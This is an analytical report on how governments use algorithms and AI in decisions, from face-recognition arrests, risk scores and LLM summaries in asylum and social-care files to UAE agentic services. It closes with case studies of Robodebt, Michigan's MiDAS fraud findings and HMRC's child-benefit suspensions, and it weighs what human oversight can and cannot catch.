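A rough calculation shows how little a witness adds if she has seen only the video. According to Green, Detroit's police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so suppose that four in every 100 people it proposes are guilty. The other rates here are invented. Suppose the police check whether each suspect's phone was near the shop, and that this is true of 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. About 13 of the 100 suspects pass, and a quarter of those are guilty. Now suppose the police instead ask the witness, who picks 80% of the guilty but also 70% of the innocent lookalikes. She picks about 70 of the 100, and fewer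 than 5% of those are guilty, which is hardly better than the 4% from the match alone.

Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still beside his face, and one detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Either detective could have made that comparison before the arrest. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows from one.

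In the example, three innocent suspects remain for every guilty one even after the phone check. When a system is wrong that often, an independent check helps a great deal but isn't enough to justify an arrest.

### When officials ignore the machine

Much of the evidence from courts suggests that judges don't simply defer to machines. As the previous section described, they often override risk scores, and in Virginia the sentencing instrument's influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available studies don't suggest judges over-rely on scores, and that this should calm fears of automation bias.

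Interviews with front-line officials gave similar results. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, found that most officials combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the second most common response, and simply deferring to it was rare. But interviews are a weak test of deference if people don't notice when a machine has influenced them.

The conclusion about judges is fair when they use risk scores, but it doesn't apply to every official or tool. A bail judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and has usually formed views about defendants over years of practice. Her court's goals may also differ from what the score measures. A police officer with a face match may have nothing to check it against except her own impression of the same two photographs.

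Over-reliance is most likely where the system is usually right, the official has no quick way to check it, and agreeing protects her from blame. Under-reliance is more likely where she has a strong opinion or has seen the system fail. Judges can also rely heavily on people, and removing the machine would not change that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

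### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining the word. He argues that the research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work. People can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by approving the output without checking it. Officials with discretion tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Explanations, a common remedy, can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

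Green's second claim is that such rules do harm by making a flawed system acceptable. An agency can praise the machine for being better than people, then answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks it. His example is Austria's public employment service, which said its algorithm for assessing job seekers was objective and precise, but called it merely a "second opinion" when the public objected. He finds the same contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing but upheld the defendant's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Courts have no reason to use a score unless it may change a sentence, and in that case the judge's discretion has to protect defendants from the score's errors, which Green doubts it can do.

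The human in the loop is also convenient to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

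The Detroit case fits her account. The companies behind the face-search system blamed the police investigation. The police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The detectives did make serious mistakes, but blaming only them overlooks the decision by senior officials and vendors to give them a system that the chief himself said was nearly always wrong.

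Defenders of oversight can accept much of this and reply that reviewers fail when agencies don't give them what they need, which is time to examine the case, authority to reject the output without penalty, and information that the machine didn't use. The child protection trial in Colorado supports this view, since its teams were free to depart from the score and knew about the new allegation, which the score left out.

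The reply has limits, because most of the bail judges in the study of overrides also had authority and extra information, yet their overrides made decisions worse. Green adds that even a reviewer who corrected all of a system's errors couldn't make an unjust use of it just. For example, someone who thinks the police should never search a crowd for faces will still object if an officer checks each match carefully.

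Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The agency's case would then go to public review. He doesn't want the machine to decide alone, but requiring this evidence seems a better starting point than assuming that a reviewer will catch the errors, particularly for arrests and detention, where each missed error means someone spends time in a cell. Green's approach could also allow a team like Colorado's, since its county could point to a trial. An agency that gives its reviewers two minutes per file would have to explain which errors it expects them to find in that time.

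## What changes when machines write and weigh the evidence?

A caseworker who distrusts a risk score can set it aside and decide from the file. That is harder when a large language model has written part of the file, because the evidence she would turn to then includes the model's words. British asylum caseworkers now read machine-written interview summaries, and some social workers use software to write up their visits. Northwestern University researchers surveyed 112 US federal judges, and 60% said they too used AI in their judicial work, though only 5% used it daily, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

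### How a model's text gets into a file

A language model can turn a recording into a transcript, summarize it in a page, find the rules that apply, draft the letter that gives reasons, or judge whether a person's account is believable. A mistake at one step usually carries over to the next. If the transcript has "my cousin" where the applicant said "my husband", the summary and the letter will probably contain the same mistake.

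The model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text from its instructions and the source document, so its sentences are fluent whether or not the source supports them. Tools that answer questions about rules often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages in a fixed collection of documents and the model then writes an answer from them. The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the right passage or the model misstates it.

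The British Home Office uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search its policy notes on applicants' home countries. Both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for both to be suspended. The Home Office finished introducing the policy tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

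*Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stresses that caseworkers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim. That describes the design correctly. But lawyers object, in a legal opinion quoted by the immigration-law site EIN, that both tools create new text instead of just indexing or organising existing text. A caseworker can read a summary instead of the transcript, which she can't do with an index.

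Some machine-written text enters files unlabelled and without the agency's knowledge. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services, and several described council staff secretly pasting internal case notes into ChatGPT.

### Omissions and inventions

An agency can estimate how often risk scores were wrong by comparing thousands of them with what happened later. A summary has no such outcome to check against, so somebody has to compare it with the source to find its errors.

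How long it takes to check a summary against the transcript depends on the type of error. To find inventions, which are statements that nothing in the transcript supports, a reviewer of a 20-sentence summary looks up 20 statements, and page references make this quick. To find omissions, she has to read the whole transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more in an asylum case.

A count of errors can also mislead, because a claim may depend on the one fact in 100 that a summary leaves out.

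Suppose a teacher tells her asylum interviewer that soldiers came to her house in March and that she left that night. Forty questions later, while talking about her family, she mentions that she hid on her aunt's farm until May and then crossed the border. The interview summary includes the soldiers and her departure in March but leaves out the farm.

The file also contains a form from her arrival, on which she gave May as the month she left her country. Both dates are correct, but without the farm they look like conflicting dates for the same event. The policy tool then returns an accurate passage about how rarely the army targets teachers in her region, so the claim now depends on whether the caseworker believes her. The caseworker decides that the dates damage her credibility. A drafting tool turns this conclusion into a well-written paragraph, and a manager who compares the refusal letter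 with the summary finds that they match.

No sentence in the summary is false. The caseworker could have searched the transcript for "May", but she had no reason to think an explanation was there. The manager's check adds little because it relies on the same summary, much as the witness in the Detroit watch theft relied on the same video as the face-search software.

A lawyer who reads the transcript for an appeal may notice that the summary left out the farm. If the teacher has no lawyer, she may never work out what went wrong, because the letter discusses her dates and doesn't mention a summary. An invented detail would be easier for her to challenge. If the letter relied on a second visit by soldiers that she had never described, she would know what to deny.

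### What the asylum pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. Caseworkers with the summary tool took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. These figures imply that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, so the caseworkers probably still read much of the transcript. The policy tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged all the times themselves.

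In the Home Office's 2024 pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a team of checkers. In ordinary use, according to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers have no duty to check a summary against the transcript, and applicants can neither see nor correct it. The current version of the tool may do better or worse than the one tested, and finding out would take another full check against the transcripts.

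Even after this screening, 23% of the 26 users who answered the survey, or about six people, weren't fully confident in the summaries. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said this limited the time they saved.

The Home Office concluded that the summary tool neither improved nor worsened decisions. Its quality assessors had checked a sample of decisions made with and without the tool, and a similar share of each passed. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe. The pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, but the Home Office doesn't report how many of them the assessors examined or whether they read the transcripts. An assessor who read only the summary and the decision would have missed the aunt's farm.

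The pilot would have been too small even with perfect checks. If the tool ruined 0.9% of decisions, all 334 cases would still turn out fine about one time in 20. So even if every case had turned out fine, we could not rule out, at the usual 95% level, harm to as many as 450 people in every 50,000 decisions.

The caseworkers the Home Office interviewed said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but people subject to automation bias often don't notice it. The pilot also had too few cases from some groups of applicants to test whether their outcomes changed. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that a model may summarise interviews less accurately when the interviewee's first language isn't English. This worry is reasonable, and a sample of transcripts from each language group would be enough to test it.

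### Transcripts and summaries in social care

Social workers' conversations can be hard to transcribe because people cry, hesitate or talk over one another. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. Whisper invented phrases more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the 1% figure can't be assumed to apply to the products that councils buy now.

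For its 2026 report *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers at English and Scottish councils about AI transcription tools. They said the tools saved time and let them focus more on the person in front of them, but they also described serious errors, including a summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. Interviews can't show how common such errors are. But a false note like this could affect someone's case for years, because later staff will read it as a colleague's record of what the person said.

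Lyu and colleagues report a near miss that one of their interviewees had heard about second-hand. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a care assessment, and the summary described something completely different. According to the interviewee, the person assessed might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker hadn't read the summary. If she had carried out the assessment herself, she could check the summary against her own memory, but a colleague who took over the case a month later would have no memory of the assessment to check it against.

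Some errors are invisible even to a careful reader who has the source. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman took a London council's real care records for 617 older people, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, put more emphasis on health problems when the person was a man. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3, from the same year, showed no significant differences by gender.

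A social worker who read only the woman's summary might find every word defensible. The difference appears only when someone compares it with the man's, and a real file has no matching summary to compare. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary plays down her poor mobility may get fewer hours of help. Rickman didn't test whether council staff would have given her fewer. His results show that an agency can choose a less biased model if it runs this kind of test before buying.

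### Court orders that two judges withdrew

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that didn't appear in the cases it cited. Wingate's order named parties who weren't in the lawsuit and relied on statements from people who appeared nowhere in the record. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual checks.

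The corrections came quickly because each order was public and the opposing lawyers knew the case well enough to notice the errors. An asylum interview summary has no such readers. The errors in the two orders were also mostly inventions, which a lawyer can find by looking up a citation. If a clerk's tool had left out the strongest argument in one side's brief, the lawyers might have assumed that the judge had read and rejected it.

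### The case for using these tools

These tools, like risk scores, should be compared with officials as they now work. Tired caseworkers also forget details from long files, and social workers who take notes by hand miss part of what clients tell them. The Home Office had a comparison group but did not publish how many facts its members overlooked, so its 9% figure cannot be compared with a human one. Delay also does harm, since an applicant who waits a year for a correct decision may spend that year apart from her children.

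The best measured benefit comes from Pakistan, whose trial courts have a large backlog and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The control group took that course without receiving JudgeGPT.

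Case statistics exist only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts by how many of their judges had received both JudgeGPT and the specific training. A district with the median share resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with no such judges, a gain of 6.3% over the average. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments didn't decline. Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, where an invented answer is more likely and takes longer to check.

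This is strong evidence that such a tool can speed up a court. The evidence on quality is weaker, because an appeal reveals an error only if the losing party notices it and can afford to challenge it. The size of the gain may depend on how overloaded Pakistan's courts were and on how few of its judges were familiar with language models beforehand.

In the British pilot, the summaries saved 23 minutes per case, which adds up to about 3,800 hours over 10,000 cases, or roughly two and a half caseworkers' working time for a year. If the summaries caused one wrong decision in every 100 cases, the Home Office would gain about 38 hours of staff time for each wrong decision. Few people would accept that when the decision may send someone back to danger. If they caused one in every 10,000, the gain would be about 3,800 hours for each wrong decision, which caseworkers could use to work much more carefully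 on difficult claims. The pilot was far too small to tell these two rates apart.

### Models as judges

Supporters also hope for consistency, and several experiments have tested models in the judge's role. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, which precedent strongly affected. Law students had responded much as GPT-4o did. Prompts designed to make the model behave more like a human judge failed.

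Posner and Saran followed this with *Silicon Formalism* (2026), in which GPT-5 had to work out which state's law applied to a dispute. It gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate, because one version of the exercise used a flexible standard that gave them discretion. Posner doesn't regard the result as a victory for the machine. In an April 2026 lecture, he noted that students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

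In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the same tension between rules and justice more broadly. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models were more rigid than the people and varied less.

A rigid decision-maker can hurt or help a citizen. A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital needs an official who will bend the rule, but a rude applicant with a valid claim is safer with a decision-maker unaffected by sympathy.

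The consistency is also narrower than these results suggest. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to very different readings of a legal text. Models can also disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which five systems advised a business on whether to break a contract for a better offer and compensate the other side. GPT-5 always recommended breaking it, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Because the systems were asked for advice, the gap may reflect different values more than different views of the law. Still, an agency that let a model decide could reverse its practice by changing supplier, even if the law stayed the same.

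In all these exercises, the model started from a written set of facts. Asylum caseworkers have to establish the facts first, often from one frightened person's testimony. If the teacher's summary left out the farm, GPT-5 might apply the credibility rules perfectly and still refuse her asylum.

### Agents that decide and execute

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as checking a record, filling in a form and taking a payment. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a target of moving 50% of its government sectors, services and operations to such systems within two years, with "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they carry out the plan.

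Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless in a comment article that month. They argue that an agent can repeat a mistake that a caseworker would have made once, and harm thousands of people before anyone notices. They also fear that a long chain of automated steps will hide where an error began, and that citizens will have to prove their innocence to a machine. Their evidence comes from older benefits and care systems that each did a single job in one agency, so it shows how automated decisions can fail but not how often agents will.

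A calculation supports their concern about chains. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time. A check between steps could catch some of these errors if it used a source other than the agent's own earlier output.

The government has since described limits that answer part of the criticism. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning for continuous audit, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He said the government had ruled out about 30% of services because a mistake would be too serious, and that any effect on a person's livelihood was a "red line". He also said the institution that deployed an agent is responsible for any harm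 it causes to a citizen.

A log of an agent's actions would help investigators reconstruct what it did. A log of its reasoning is less dependable because, as Posner said in his lecture, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

So far the agents mostly handle routine transactions. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, lists automatic licence renewals in Abu Dhabi, electricity and water connections in Dubai, and a trade licence that an agent renewed in Ajman. The red line is hard to draw even for a trade licence, because automatic approval does a shopkeeper no harm but a wrong refusal could close her shop. In the reported remarks, Al Olama does not say whether an agent may refuse a renewal or must pass the case to an official.

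WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved a full strategy in November 2026. The strategy keeps the 50% target but describes it as a move to models "supported by Agentic AI", which could leave more decisions to officials. It also aims to halve the time operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. The accuracy target could mean 90% fewer errors, because accuracy can't rise by 90% if, for example, 95% of outputs are already correct. Errors would then fall from 5% to 0.5%, but the government can show this only if it measures the error rate before it deploys the agents.

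## How has incompetence harmed citizens at scale?

The largest documented failures came from systems much simpler than an AI agent. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a year's income over 26 fortnights, Michigan's unemployment agency ran claims through fixed if-then rules, and Britain's tax authority compared a list of parents with a list of airline passengers. None of these methods involves machine learning. Together they led to false debts, fraud findings or stopped payments for more than 400,000 people, although the stated aim of each was to recover or protect public money.

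### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records show income for the whole year. Robodebt therefore used income averaging, which assumes that a person earned the same amount every fortnight.

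Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those months. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would entitle her to only A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

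Her tax record and its yearly total are correct, but the claim about when she earned the money is false. Averaging does no harm to people with steady wages, but it gives wrong results for those who move in and out of work, and many people need benefits because their work is irregular. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the inquiry, gives students as another example, because their academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging also misses real overpayments. If a man earned A$26,000 during the half-year when he claimed benefits and hid all of it, averaging would find only half of that income.

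The scheme raised debts without payslips or bank statements, which could have shown when people earned their income. In the inquiry's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". To dispute a debt, people needed proof of what they had earned in particular fortnights, perhaps from an employer they had left five years earlier.

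Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). The royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). Refunds cannot repair that loss, even if nobody can establish how much a notice contributed to any one death.

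The government had plenty of warning. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that an appeals tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, yet the scheme stayed in place. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. The inquiry heard that some officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, which is worse than incompetence.

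Lawyers filed a class action in the month the government backed down. A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The inquiry's findings then led to an appeal against that settlement and to a second settlement of A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), almost eleven years after the scheme began. About 125,000 registered claimants (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*) will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each.

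### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could accuse someone of unemployment fraud, find them guilty and start collecting the money without an official looking at the case. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software searched claimants' records for discrepancies, flagged a case, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and then decided the case using logic trees, which are branching sets of fixed rules.

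Under one of those rules, claimants who didn't return the questionnaire received a fraud finding, and so did claimants who ticked certain answers, according to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. Claimants had ten days to reply, and the questionnaire went to their online accounts with the agency, according to an earlier ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The system searched six years of old claims, so some questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used.

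Another faulty inference closely resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, she appeared to have earned $500 in each of the seven weeks she claimed benefits.

The state's first review of MiDAS's fraud findings produced a now-famous error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Reviewers had looked at 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% therefore covers only the fraud findings reviewed by then. The share of all claimants whom MiDAS judged wrongly would be far lower, because the system never accused most of them.

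Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) states that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. The 93% figure therefore doesn't mean that 93% were entitled to the money. This is the agency's own account, and it had an interest in making its errors look less serious. But a person who misunderstood a form may have to repay the money, and she shouldn't also pay a fraud penalty.

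The final review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. In all, it reversed about 44,000, or 70%. Some of the people whose findings were reversed may have committed fraud, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't.

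In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible and declared its findings void, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's ruling in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He got his money back after disputing the findings for about ten months. Most others had to wait for the review, which ended in August 2017 with more than $20.8 million in refunds under way. The court did not rule until July 2022 that such claimants could sue for damages.

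### The British child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who moves abroad usually loses the benefit, but few parents have to confirm where they live before the child turns 16. HMRC therefore had good reason to look for another way to check. It asked the Home Office to compare claimants with airline passenger records and return the names of those who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

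According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the errors arose partly because airlines submit passengers' details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. One family did not board because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry looked as if it had never returned, as did people who left from Northern Ireland and came back through Dublin and across the land border.

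HMRC knew that the travel data were only a lead. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked PAYE, the system through which employers report pay and tax, and dropped people who still seemed to have a job in Britain. Those staff weren't available when the full rollout began in August 2025. HMRC thought the check too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only afterwards. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for an absence before their child was born.

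HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. It then sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to parents who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, who were probably the majority. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, suspended each payment. But staff did so before hearing from the parent or looking at her employment record, so they had almost nothing to check the match against.

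HMRC's early figures on how many of these parents were entitled to the benefit were wrong. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (about 71%) by the end of December. HMRC later found that its count included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a September letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), lowered the December figure to 12,800. By late July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 parents (roughly 60%) as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible.

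The timing of the replies also distorted the early results. Only 8% of the closed cases had turned out to be ineligible at the end of December, but the share was 41% by the end of February. Parents who are at home and short of money reply quickly, while people who have emigrated may not reply at all.

Even the final figures are approximate. HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't respond, some of whom may have been eligible but never saw the letter or couldn't gather the documents. But it later let parents confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in Britain, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible.

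Northern Ireland did much worse than average, with 744 of 826 claimants, or 90%, eligible. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from there, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. That is hard to accept if the pattern in the pilot was at all similar, because about 126 of the 140 would then have been eligible, compared with 64 at the pilot's average rate, and a simple breakdown by region would have shown the difference.

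A household without savings can miss a bill when its child benefit suddenly stops, even though the benefit is modest and HMRC backdated the payments it restored. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of those it had wrongly cut off.

HMRC corrected the problems much faster than the authorities in Australia and Michigan did. It changed its procedure within two to four weeks of the problems emerging and finished 93% of the eligible parents' cases by the end of December. It estimates the savings from the exercise at £60 million. The National Audit Office doesn't want the episode to deter HMRC from using such data, and the pilot supports that view, because more than half of the matches investigated were ineligible. HMRC had good reason to ask parents where they lived when the travel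 records raised doubts, but it should not have stopped their payments before asking.

### A common sequence

| | Robodebt | Michigan | UK child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty inference | Income arrives evenly through the year | Silence or averaged wages show fraud | No recorded return flight means living abroad |
| Missing check | Payslips for each fortnight | An investigator, in most cases | Employment records |
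| Who had to prove the point | The recipient | The claimant | The parent |
| Early warning | Tribunal rulings and public criticism | Appeals in nearly 5,000 cases | Phone calls, press reports and MPs |
| Time until the method stopped | Over four years | 22 months | About three months |

The British case fits the sequence least well. HMRC had tested its inference but then removed part of the tested process, so the pilot's results no longer applied. HMRC also reacted without a court ordering it to.

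At least outside Australia, lawsuits did more to compensate people than to stop the harm. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. When it settled a lawsuit in 2017, it stressed that the agreement reflected many changes it had already made (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). Court cases are slow, and someone who owes a few hundred dollars can seldom afford to bring one alone.

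Moving the burden of proof to citizens also hides an agency's errors. If the agency counts everyone who doesn't reply as a fraudster or an emigrant, each unread letter counts as a success in its statistics. Suppose an agency accuses 1,000 people, of whom 700 are innocent. If 300 of them prove their innocence and the other 400 never see the letter, the agency will report that 70% of its accusations were right, when only 30% were.

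The measures agencies watched made this worse. Michigan's fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, which could be mistaken for good enforcement. HMRC tracked the losses it had prevented but had no direct measure of claimants' experience. It noted that complaints about child benefit overall hadn't risen, but the suspensions affected only about one family in 290, too few for their complaints to stand out in the total.

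These cases are a biased sample because people studied them after they had gone wrong. Other agencies may have dropped a check or asked citizens for proof without causing a scandal, because their data were better or because nobody found out. The sequence these cases share is therefore a good list of warning signs, but it can't show how often such shortcuts end in disaster.

### Was the policy at fault, and did the machine only multiply it?

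The false debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme came from a bad rule, which averaged a year's income, and the software carried out that rule correctly. A clerk applying it by hand would have reached the same debts, which is a reason to blame whoever chose the rule rather than the machine. But automation increased the number of people harmed. Staff time usually limits how many people an agency can pursue on weak evidence, and a clerk may notice that a debtor was out of work. Automation removed much of that limit and made it practical to pursue hundreds of thousands of people with a bad rule.

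In Michigan, the same law applied whether or not staff took part in a decision, but the agency reversed 85% of the decisions made by the computer alone and 44% of those involving staff. If the policy had been the whole problem, the two shares should have been similar. The comparison is rough, because the cases that reached an investigator may have been different from the start.

Even so, 44% is too high to blame on automation alone. About halfway through its review of the staff-involved cases, the agency had traced 72% of the reversals to the practice of averaging wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor has since disallowed that practice. Officials who follow a bad rule make the same mistake as software that follows it, so adding a person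 to the process does little unless that person is allowed to question the rule.

In Britain the residency rule was reasonable and didn't change between the pilot and the rollout. The missing employment check caused serious harm, but not all of it. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, about 37% of those wrongly suspended. Some 9,000 other eligible families would probably have lost their payments even with that check in place, because HMRC stopped the money before asking questions. It had done the same to 1,411 eligible claimants in the pilot. Officials chose to make families go without payments while their eligibility was in doubt, and better software wouldn't have changed that.

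The causes of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal also need to be separated, because a risk-selection model, a harsh repayment law and the conduct of staff all contributed. A selection model determines whom officials examine, a repayment law determines how much people must repay after a mistake, and staff determine whether anyone listens to an explanation.

Suppose a parent can't document €200 of a €10,000 benefit. If the law requires her to repay only the €200, being unfairly selected for a check means some lost time and a small bill, but if she must repay the whole €10,000, even a fair selection could ruin her. A biased model adds a further wrong by placing that risk mainly on certain groups. The number of families in debt therefore doesn't measure the model's errors. The number of children taken into care reflects them even less directly, since that step requires separate decisions about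 each family.

The rival explanation is thus largely right about where the errors began. The claim that the machine "only" multiplied them is less convincing, because without that multiplication a bad rule might have harmed just a few hundred people before someone objected.

### Why one shared error harms so many people at once

Suppose 100 caseworkers handle 1,000 claims each. Each has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of misreading a rule in a way that harms a fifth of her claimants. On average, five will misread it and harm 1,000 people in total. The total will exceed 2,000 only about one time in 100.

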